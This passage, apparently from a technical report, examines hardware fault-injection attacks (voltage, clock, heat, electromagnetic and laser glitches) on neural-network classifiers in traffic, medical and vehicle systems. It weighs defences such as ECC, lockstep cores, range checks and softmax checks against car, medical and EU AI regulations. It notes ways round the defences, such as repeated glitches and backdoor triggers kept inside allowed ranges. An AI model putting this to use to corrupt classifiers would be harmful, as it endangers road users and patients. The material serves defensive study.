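If ten cases of tampering had occurred and investigators had a 5% chance of recognising each one, the chance that they would miss all ten would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If they had a 50% chance of recognising each one, it would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. An empty record is therefore compatible with a handful of cases when poor logs make tampering hard to recognise. It is harder to reconcile with hundreds, because even at the 5% recognition rate, investigators would have only a 0.6% chance of missing all of 100 cases.

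An indirect attack is easier to find because an implant is a physical object and an altered model differs from the maker's copy. But if the implant loads the model at every start, removing the implant before the inspection removes most of the evidence.

### Traffic cameras and signals

The fault experiments on running classifiers mostly used development boards and a USB stick, so the exposure of finished devices has to be inferred from how engineers usually build them. The table gives typical arrangements, but individual products differ.

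| Use | Who can reach the hardware | Power and cooling | What the output decides | Checks and fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic or surveillance camera | Maintenance crews, passers-by with a ladder | Mains or network cable, often no fan | A count, an alert or a number plate | Staff may review alerts; a lost picture is visible |
| Traffic signal control | Anyone who can open the street cabinet | Mains, in a cabinet that the sun can heat | Whether a vehicle is waiting | A separate monitor blocks conflicting green lights; signals can follow a timetable |
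| Wearable heart monitor | Wearer, household, clinic | Battery, close to skin temperature | Whether to flag a heart rhythm | A clinician can read the recording |
| Automated insulin pump | Wearer, household, clinic | Battery, close to skin temperature | Size of the next dose | Dose limits and alarms; a preset rate if the sensor fails |
| Hospital image analysis | Computer staff, service technicians | Mains with backup, air-conditioned room | Which scan or spot to examine first | A radiologist reads the scan as well |

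Roadside equipment is the easiest to approach and has the weakest cooling. The best evidence on it concerns heat. In *An Empirical Study of Thermal Attacks on Edge Platforms*, Duchatellier, Holmes and colleagues (2021) tested a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer that can process camera images on site. To imitate an attack, they ran a program that kept every processor core busy, which more than doubled the computer's power consumption and nearly doubled its temperature. The chip took over four minutes to cool down.

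In a separate run, they removed the fan and heat sinks and ran image-recognition and other vision tasks on the computer. These tasks alone heated the processor to between 79 and 88 °C, and at the peak it cut its clock from 1,500 to about 600 MHz. With a network that recognises objects in photographs, a fan running at constant speed shortened the computing time by more than 30% compared with no cooling. They report similar observations on a Google Coral board and on the Jetson TX2, the module with the Tegra X2 chip. They did not count wrong labels.

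If a camera's speed depends entirely on the processor's clock, such a slowdown would reduce ten classified pictures a second to four. A car that crosses the camera's view in two seconds would appear in eight pictures instead of twenty, which is still plenty for a traffic count but could be too few for reading a number plate that is sharp in only one or two of them. An attacker who can run programs on the device would not need to go near it to cause this slowdown. Duchatellier and colleagues warn that the operator might not notice, because an ordinary vision program heats the chip in much the same way.

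Someone standing next to the camera can more simply cover the lens, turn the camera away or cut the cable. Each takes seconds and works on any model. The operator can see that the camera has failed, but that may not help if nobody is watching at the time. Voltage tampering would make sense mainly for someone who needs the camera to appear to work normally while it misses a particular vehicle. That requires control over the label, which the physical attacks achieved only when the attacker had unusual access or the network had been altered.

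Traffic signal controllers often use a camera to detect waiting vehicles. If the camera's classifier misses a car, the driver may wait at a red light longer than necessary. If it detects cars that don't exist, the controller gives green to an empty road. Neither error gives green to two conflicting directions, because the classifier does not control the lamps directly, and a separate monitor typically switches the junction to flashing lights if the controller outputs conflicting greens. An attacker who has opened the cabinet can disable the signals at the power switch, whereas tampering with the classifier would cause little more than congestion, though the congestion would be harder to explain.

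### Heart monitors, insulin pumps and hospital scans

A wearable heart monitor is hard to overheat or tamper with while it is on its wearer's body. Skin keeps it far below the temperatures at which the lamp and the hot plate caused errors, and a strong heat source would hurt the wearer before it caused errors in the monitor. The monitor has no power cable that an outsider could disturb, so someone who wanted to glitch its voltage would have to borrow it, open a sealed case and solder wires to a very small board.

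The consequences of a wrong label depend on how the monitor uses it. If the monitor only sorts a long recording for a doctor, the raw signal is still available, and a second program or a trained reader can correct the label. A missed alert is more serious when the wearer relies on the device to call for help. But one wrong heartbeat label would seldom suppress an alert, because irregular rhythms usually last for many beats. A lasting error in the weights could suppress it, as could an empty battery or a loose electrode. Battery and electrode problems are much more common than lasting weight errors, and a well-designed monitor warns the wearer about them.

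Insulin dosing leaves less time for correction. An automated pump reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the dose every few minutes, without anyone approving each change. It usually calculates the dose with a control formula rather than a classifier, so evidence about image classifiers hardly applies to it. A wrong value in that formula would directly affect the dose, much as errors in openpilot's last layers directly affected the steering. Fixed dose limits and an independent alarm from the sensor can contain such an error if they don't depend on the same disturbed chip.

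Software that analyses hospital scans runs on servers or workstations in rooms with controlled temperature and backup power. Patients and visitors rarely get near these machines, and an outsider is more likely to attack through the network. A temporary computing error also does less lasting damage than it would in a vehicle. The hospital keeps the scan, so staff can analyse it again on another machine, and a radiologist normally reads it whether or not the software has marked anything.

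The risk is greatest where the software sets the order in which patients are handled. If it fails to flag a scan that shows a stroke, the scan may wait in the queue, and a correct reading an hour later may come too late for the best treatment. A damaged model could cause this delay for many patients in a row. Switching the server off would delay only the warnings, and staff would know that they had to work without them. A silent error in hospital imaging can therefore be worse than a deliberate shutdown, but anyone with enough access to cause one through the power supply could usually change the software or its settings instead.

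## Protections and the rules that require them

A manufacturer can stop a voltage or temperature fault at several points, from the lock on the cabinet to the program that acts on the classifier's label. Every protection misses some faults, and a small miss rate matters more against an attacker than against accidental faults, because an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a detector catches 99% of faults. If the device only logs each alarm, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one fault through. If the device locks itself after the third alarm, the chance falls to 3%.

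### Locks, regulators and capacitors

A lock, a sealed case and a switch that reports when someone opens it keep a passer-by away from the supply wires, and keep a magnetic coil away from the chip. They do little against an owner or a workshop. Inside the case, regulators hold the supply steady, and capacitors beside the chip store charge for moments when the regulator reacts too slowly. While a capacitor alone feeds the chip, the voltage falls by

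voltage drop = current × time / capacitance

Capacitors can bridge only very short dips in supply voltage. If a chip draws 5 amperes from 100 microfarads of capacitance, its voltage falls by 50 mV in a microsecond, well within the 280 mV guardband of the ZCU102 boards. After 10 microseconds it has fallen by 500 mV, and such a board would have crashed.

On a workbench, attackers can bypass these parts with a soldering iron, as Bittner and colleagues did on the Tegra board. The EMFI attacks by Hommes and colleagues worked with the capacitors in place because a magnetic pulse induces currents inside the chip.

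A sealed case also traps heat, so a classifier inside it may slow down unless the maker fits a larger heat sink.

### Monitors on the chip

A voltage monitor compares the supply with a reference and resets the chip or raises an alarm when the voltage leaves its permitted range. A timing monitor checks whether signals still arrive on time. In every clock cycle, it sends a signal through a chain of gates slightly slower than the slowest real calculation. With the 1 ns clock period and 0.90 ns path used earlier, a 0.95 ns chain would be late once delays grew by about 5%, whereas the real calculation fails at 11%. One such circuit can detect low voltage, an early clock tick and, on chips that slow down when hot, overheating.

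A design called Razor checks the real calculations by storing results a second time, slightly later, and comparing the two copies. Salami, Unsal and Cristal Kestelman (2019) cite it in *Evaluating Built-in ECC of FPGA on-chip Memories* as an example of a protection that needs additional circuits or a redesigned chip.

Monitors miss disturbances that don't reach them. *Shoot on (Core)Sight* (2026) describes a laser attack on the RP2350, a Raspberry Pi microcontroller, that restored debugging access the researchers had permanently disabled in the chip's settings. The chip's glitch detector was set to its highest sensitivity. A laser can change a few transistors without lowering the supply voltage, which leaves little for a power or timing detector to measure. The attack required expensive equipment and did not involve a classifier. A short magnetic pulse could also go undetected if it disturbed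 only a part of the chip far from the monitor.

Manufacturers can make voltage sensors more sensitive, but then ordinary events may set off the alarm, such as the dip in a car's supply voltage whenever the starter motor turns. Temperature sensors track slow heating well but react far too slowly to detect a glitch.

### What ECC repairs and what it only detects

A common error-correcting code adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data. Each check bit records whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. If one bit flips, the combination of failed checks identifies it, and the memory flips it back. Two flips produce a combination that matches no single bit, so the memory can report the error but can't repair it. Three flips can produce the same combination as a single flip elsewhere, so the memory changes a correct bit and adds a fourth error.

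Salami and colleagues tested this code in 2019 on a Xilinx VC707 board. They lowered the voltage of the FPGA's memory blocks from 1 V until the board crashed at 0.54 V. Errors began below 0.61 V and reached 652 per megabit just before the crash. At that point the code repaired more than 90% of the errors, detected another 7% and missed the rest. They also used the same memory to run a network that recognizes handwritten digits.

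| Condition | Wrong labels | Memory power |
|---|---|---|
| Normal voltage | 2.56% | 2.4 W |
| 0.54 V without ECC | 6.15% | 0.198 W |
| 0.54 V with ECC | 3.12% | 0.211 W |

The error-correcting code (ECC) removed most of the added errors and used 13 milliwatts, or about 7% of the memory's power at that voltage. Its check bits take up an eighth as much storage as the data. *Power and Accuracy of Multi-Layer Perceptrons (MLPs) under Reduced-voltage FPGA BRAMs Operation* (2020) reports that combining ECC with a second protection kept the accuracy loss to at most 0.1% on the same type of board.

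As the voltage fell, single bit flips appeared first, then double flips, then larger groups, because a bit that fails at one voltage also fails at every lower one. A rising number of repairs is therefore an early warning of slow undervolting, though not of a sudden glitch. A device could respond by slowing its clock or restoring its voltage before there are more flips than the error-correcting code can repair.

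A large disturbance can flip more bits than the memory can repair. Breier, Kučerák and Hou fired an electromagnetic pulse at a memory chip and flipped 6 to 7.5% of the bits in a 4-megabyte window. If 6.5% of the bits flip independently, only about 5% of the 72-bit words have no flip or a single repairable one. Another 10% have two flips, and 85% have three or more. The memory could not restore the data, but the window holds about half a million words, so some 50,000 of them would produce double-error reports and the memory would almost certainly detect the attack.

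Detecting tampering helps only if the device then responds safely, such as by discarding the current result and reloading the weights. If the software only logs the errors, the network keeps using the damaged weights.

ECC also protects only stored numbers. In the ZCU102 tests, the arithmetic failed while the memory stayed at its normal voltage, so ECC would have detected no errors in the weights even though the labels became random.

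### Two processors on one supply

In a lockstep design, two processor cores run the same program, often a few clock cycles apart, and a circuit compares their outputs. A cosmic ray that hits one core causes a mismatch. A very short glitch may also cause one when the cores are offset, since they are executing different instructions when the glitch occurs. The comparison can't show which core is right, so the usual response is a reset. It also can't detect errors that occur equally in both cores or wrong data that both receive. The second core roughly doubles the processor's area and power, which is acceptable for a small controller but a heavy burden for an accelerator with thousands of multipliers.

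Two processors on one supply and one cooling plate can suffer a common-cause failure. Safety engineers often estimate this with a factor β, the share of failures that come from a shared cause. If each processor fails with probability q, then

P(both fail) ≈ β × q + ((1 − β) × q)²

With q = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the probability that both processors fail is about 0.000051. If the failures were fully independent, it would be 0.000001, so a shared cause behind 5% of failures makes a double failure about 50 times more likely. An attacker who lowers the shared supply voltage brings β close to 1, and the second processor then adds little protection against failure.

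Even so, the comparison may still detect the attack, because two processors that fail together may give different wrong answers. On the three ZCU102 boards, errors began at voltages up to 31 mV apart. If two such chips shared a slowly falling supply, one could start making errors while the other was still correct. Two cores on one die probably differ less, and Electronic Specifier's *Safety critical MCUs* warns that sharing a die makes common-cause faults a greater concern. Shared heat can also slow both processors equally, so they miss the same camera frames and their outputs still agree.

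Speakers at SHA2017, a hacker camp in the Netherlands, reported that lockstep did not prevent fault injection in chips certified for the most demanding safety level in cars, contrary to a common belief. A shared failure is less likely with separate power supplies and clocks, different chip designs, and a separately powered watchdog (a simple circuit that resets a computer when it stops responding).

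### Three copies in a traffic-light controller

Software can also provide redundancy on a single processor. Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*, using a microcontroller that ran a simulated junction. Q-learning is a trial-and-error method that keeps a table rating each action in each situation. The controller chose whichever of two signal phases had the higher value, much as a classifier picks the class with the highest logit, and kept updating the table as it ran.

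Without protection, one voltage glitch that wrote an infinite value into the table raised the accumulated waiting time from about 133 to 19,500 seconds. The damage lasted for the rest of the run, although fewer than 4% of the table's entries became corrupted.

The protected version stored three copies of the table and corrected any copy that the other two outvoted. Slooff and colleagues then made 200 attempts with a glitch chosen to corrupt one copy. In 72 attempts, the glitch corrupted the table and the vote repaired it. The other 128 halted the device. The team did not attack the voting step in this test. In a smaller test game, voltage glitches could still change the chosen action, though less consistently than without the protection. Clock glitches mostly failed there, but the team tried them on only about the first tenth of the table update.

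Data that all three copies share remains a weak point. If a glitch corrupts the reward, the number that measures how well the program's last action worked, all three copies learn from the same wrong number, so voting does not reveal the error. A classifier with three copies of its weights would have the same problem with a corrupted camera image.

| Copies of the table | Program size | Clock cycles to choose an action | Compared with one copy |
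|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,676 bytes | 376 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 20,968 bytes | 1,029 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 21,476 bytes | 1,611 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 22,052 bytes | 2,182 | 5.8 |

The protection adds little program code but considerable running time. Storing three copies of a network with 100 megabytes of weights would also take 300 megabytes of memory.

### Putting sensitive layers on sturdier hardware

Devices with several accelerators can run the layers most sensitive to errors on the most reliable one. *AFarePart* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2025) automates this choice. It tries many ways of dividing a network between two accelerators, simulates bit flips, and searches for divisions that keep accuracy high without using much more time or energy. The table compares AFarePart with an existing tool that ignores faults, when bit flips affect both weights and inputs.

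| Network | Correct labels, existing tool | Correct labels, AFarePart | Change in computing time | Change in energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 41.5% | 69.2% | +14% | −12% |
| SqueezeNet | 38.2% | 61.8% | +17% | +40% |
| ResNet18 | 70.5% | 81.2% | +2% | +7% |

Debnath and colleagues report average increases of 9.7% in time and 4.3% in energy, but energy use rises much more for SqueezeNet, a network designed for small devices.

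These results provide little evidence of how well the method would withstand an attack. The simulated faults flipped only the lowest 4 bits of 16-bit numbers, each with a probability of 20%, whereas late signals in integer accumulators mostly corrupt the highest bits. Debnath and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the highest bits need other protection. The method also assumes that one accelerator is more reliable than the other, but an attacker could target the reliable one or disturb a power supply that both share.

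The program can also redivide the network during operation if accuracy drops by more than a set amount. A camera on the road has no correct labels to measure accuracy against, so it would have to run stored test pictures from time to time.

### Range checks on activations

Faults in floating-point numbers can produce values far larger than any the network computes in normal operation. A range check clips them to the limits observed in fault-free runs, as Ranger did in the driving tests by Schmedding and colleagues.

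*A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) introduced Ranger. It reduced the rate of silent errors from 14.92% to 0.44% in six classifiers and from 23.76% to 2.49% in two steering networks. It did not reduce normal accuracy and needed negligible extra memory and time. The tested faults were random and brief, like those from radiation.

When several values are too large, clipping makes them all equal. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes an alternative that scales them down in proportion. If the bounds are 0 and 10 and a fault produces values of 500 and 1,000 among otherwise normal ones, clipping turns both into 10. Scaling turns them into roughly 5 and 10, which keeps their order.

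A range check can raise an alarm instead of changing the number. *ProGIP* (2025) adds two such detectors to programs that recognize unfamiliar pictures. In a test with 2.4 million injected faults, they caught 97.7% of critical faults and lengthened the computation by 0.84%. That test, too, covered only accidental faults.

Range checks miss errors that produce plausible values. In the earlier example, a flipped weight lowered the "stop" logit from 6.00 to 3.44 and changed the label, although both values were plausible. The checks may also help 8-bit networks less than floating-point ones, because 8-bit numbers already have narrow limits. An attacker who has planted a backdoor could choose a trigger value inside the permitted range.

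### Checking the last step

A device can guard against the softmax attack with less computation than repeating the whole inference. Lee and colleagues made the program count the classes in each loop to check that none was missed, and check that the probabilities added up to 1. The second check works only if the program recomputes the powers of e in the second loop. Suppose the classes are "speed limit", "stop" and "yield", in that order, with logits of 4, 6 and 1, and a glitch ends the first loop after one class. The total is then e⁴, and dividing the recomputed powers by it gives 1, 7.39 and 0.05. These add up to 8.44, so the device raises an alarm. If the program had reused the stored values, the sum would have been exactly 1 and the attack would have passed this check.

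The team glitched the clock while the protected network classified 10,000 handwritten digits. The checks caught the fault and stopped the device in 92.56% of the attempts. The network gave the right label in 7.19% and a wrong one in 0.25%. The 25 wrong labels may not be successful attacks, because the undisturbed network mislabels about 4% of digits and would normally make about 31 mistakes among the 744 that caused no alarm.

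For yes-or-no networks that end in sigmoid, the program applied the inverse function, log(y / (1 − y)), to the output y and compared the result with the original input. When a fault skips the sign reversal, the result has the wrong sign. This check caught every fault. Both functions took about 89% longer, which hardly matters because they account for very little of the total inference time.

An earlier preprint from the same group, *A Countermeasure to Glitch-based Fault Injection Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, tested the softmax check against voltage glitches as well and reports 100% detection for both methods. Neither paper describes an attack on the checks. A second glitch might skip the alarm, and researchers have built equipment that delivers several coordinated voltage glitches to defeat such protections. The checks also don't detect faults in earlier layers, because softmax produces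 valid probabilities even from wrong logits.

Makers can add software protections through an update. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Secure Design for the Internet of Things* argues that software can prevent most common hardware attacks on microcontrollers, or make them much harder, even in devices already in use.

### Running the same picture twice

Repeated inference catches temporary faults in any layer. Two runs take at least twice as long, so at 30 frames a second, a network that needs 15 milliseconds per run could classify each frame twice but not three times. Repeating only the last layer would take less computation and still cover the point where clock glitches did the most damage in Ordoñez and Yang's tests.

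Running the classifier twice helps less the more reliably an attacker can cause the same error. If a glitch produces the chosen label in 13% of runs, two independent runs both produce it 1.7% of the time. Hommes and colleagues achieved nearly 100% success with voltage glitches, and at that rate a second identical run would hardly help if the attacker could glitch both. Damaged weights also give the same wrong label both times, so the device should reload the weights and check them against a stored checksum before relying on a second run.

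Randomized self-reduction makes the repetitions differ, and Hommes and colleagues list it among the protections that researchers have adapted to small neural networks. To multiply a weight w by an activation x, the program picks a random number r and uses the identity

w × x = w × (x + r) − w × r

One way to check the product of a weight w and an input x is to compute w(x + r) − wr with two different values of r and compare the results. If w = 3 and x = 4, then r = 7 gives 33 − 21 = 12, and r = 2 gives 18 − 6 = 12. A fault that affects the same step in both calculations will usually produce different wrong answers, which the comparison reveals. The method needs several multiplications instead of one, and it cannot correct a weight that was already wrong in memory.

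### Does an alarm hand the attacker an off switch?

After an alarm, a device can discard the frame, reload its weights, switch to a backup, or stop. Critics object that an attacker could disable the device by triggering alarms on purpose, and in the traffic-light tests, 64% of the glitches did halt the protected controller.

The alarm gives little extra help to an attacker who has to touch the device, because he could already stop it by cutting its cable, and a glitch often crashes it. When Slooff and colleagues aimed voltage glitches at the unprotected controller's choice of phase, 99 to 100% of the attempts in one series crashed it and none changed the phase. A halted signal controller can switch to a timetable or flashing lights, but one with a corrupted table keeps running badly.

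The objection is stronger when software can cause the fault, because one intruder could set off alarms in many cars at once. It also matters for a car at motorway speed, where a sudden shutdown is itself dangerous. The car must keep steering and braking until it can hand control to the driver or stop at the roadside. *A Triple Core Lock-Step (TCLS) ARM Cortex-R5 Processor*, by Iturbe, Venu and colleagues, proposes a third core for this purpose. When one core disagrees, the other two outvote it and the system keeps working. All three would still fail together if they shared a power supply that failed, so the backup that stops the car needs its own power.

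False alarms are another limit. A camera at 30 frames a second makes 108,000 inferences an hour, so one false alarm per million inferences would stop the car about every nine hours. Requiring two alarms in a row would raise the average interval to about nine million hours if false alarms were independent, but it would also delay the response to a real fault by one frame.

The device can also wait longer after each alarm to prevent endless retries. If the wait starts at one second and doubles each time, 20 failed attempts take 12 days. This lets a device recover after a few accidental alarms, unlike a permanent lock. It works only if the alarm count survives a restart.

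### What car standards require

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, deals with malfunctions and sets no test for resistance to deliberate glitches. It grades safety functions from A to D, with D the most demanding. Its usual targets for grade D are fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours and protection against 99% of the single faults that could be dangerous. The 2018 edition also requires makers to analyse failures with a shared cause, such as a common power supply, and to keep their safety and cybersecurity teams in contact.

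Piper, Winter and colleagues note in *On the Effective Use of Fault Injection* that the standard strongly recommends fault injection for testing safety mechanisms but gives very little guidance on how to do it. A manufacturer can therefore follow the recommendation by injecting random bit flips in software, without ever glitching the power supply.

Tampering falls under ISO/SAE 21434 (2021), the standard for cybersecurity in cars. It requires makers to identify threats, judge the possible harm and the feasibility of each attack, and decide how to treat the risk. It does not require any particular circuit, such as a glitch detector. The decision depends on how the maker rates feasibility. One method in the standard's annex is based only on how close an attacker must get, and attacks that need physical access receive the lowest rating. Another is based on time, skill, knowledge, opportunity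 and equipment, and could give a higher rating to a glitch attack carried out with cheap tools and a practice board from a scrapyard.

UN Regulation 155 makes such risk management a condition for approving a vehicle. In the European Union it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024, but the United States does not apply it. The regulation's list of threats includes manipulated electronic hardware and sensors but does not name voltage or temperature faults. The matching measure is to prevent and detect unauthorised access. The regulation also requires makers to provide data for analysing attempted and successful attacks, which could help investigators if that data included voltage and clock alarms.

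Testers already use glitches under Regulation 155. *Bypassing debug password protection on the RH850 family using fault injection*, by the security company Quarkslab, studies glitches as a way past the debugging password of a family of car microcontrollers. It explains that, under the regulation, the company's testers often have to verify that an attacker cannot alter a controller's software. These tests cover attacks that alter software, but not whether a glitch can change a classifier's label while the car is driving.

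ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance on AI in road vehicles. It covers inadequate network performance, development mistakes and random hardware errors, but not deliberate tampering. A manufacturer would also have to apply ISO/SAE 21434 to cover a glitched classifier, and neither document limits how often a glitch may change a label.

AEC-Q100, an industry standard for testing car chips, sorts them by the surrounding temperatures in which they must work.

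| Grade | Temperature range |
|---|---|
| 0 | −40 to 150 °C |
| 1 | −40 to 125 °C |
| 2 | −40 to 105 °C |
| 3 | −40 to 85 °C |

A grade 0 chip is harder to overheat than a grade 3 chip, but all four grades have the same lower temperature limit, so a better grade does not guarantee extra margin against chilling. The tests cover ageing and normal operation, and a grade does not show how a chip behaves when someone changes its temperature and lowers its voltage at the same time.

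### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act deals with accidents and attacks separately. High-risk systems must withstand faults and errors as far as possible, for example through redundancy or a fail-safe plan. They must also resist outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change a system's output or performance. A voltage glitch fits the general wording of this second requirement, although the article's examples are attacks on data and models, such as corrupted training data and misleading inputs.

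These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including safety components in road traffic management. AI that controls a junction could qualify, but a camera that only counts cars probably would not. The later date applies to AI in products that already need approval under other EU laws.

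Article 2 exempts AI covered by the EU's vehicle-approval laws from most of the Act, including Article 15. The Commission must instead take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new technical rules under those laws. Until it does, the duty to protect a car's classifier from tampering comes mainly from Regulation 155.

### Medical devices

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires makers to protect devices, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop them from working as intended. It covers tampering in general terms and does not mention glitches. For medical AI that needs approval by an outside body, the AI Act as adopted in 2024 adds the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements of Article 15.

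In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act applies to medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Makers must show reasonable assurance that such a device is secure, have a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses, and list its software components. The section does not cover a device that cannot connect to the internet, even if someone could open it and glitch its chip. Nonbinding guidance from the Food and Drug Administration addresses physical access by recommending restricted debugging ports and seals that show when someone has opened the case. A seal does nothing during an attack, but a clinic that finds one broken can take a heart monitor out of use before anyone relies on its next reading.
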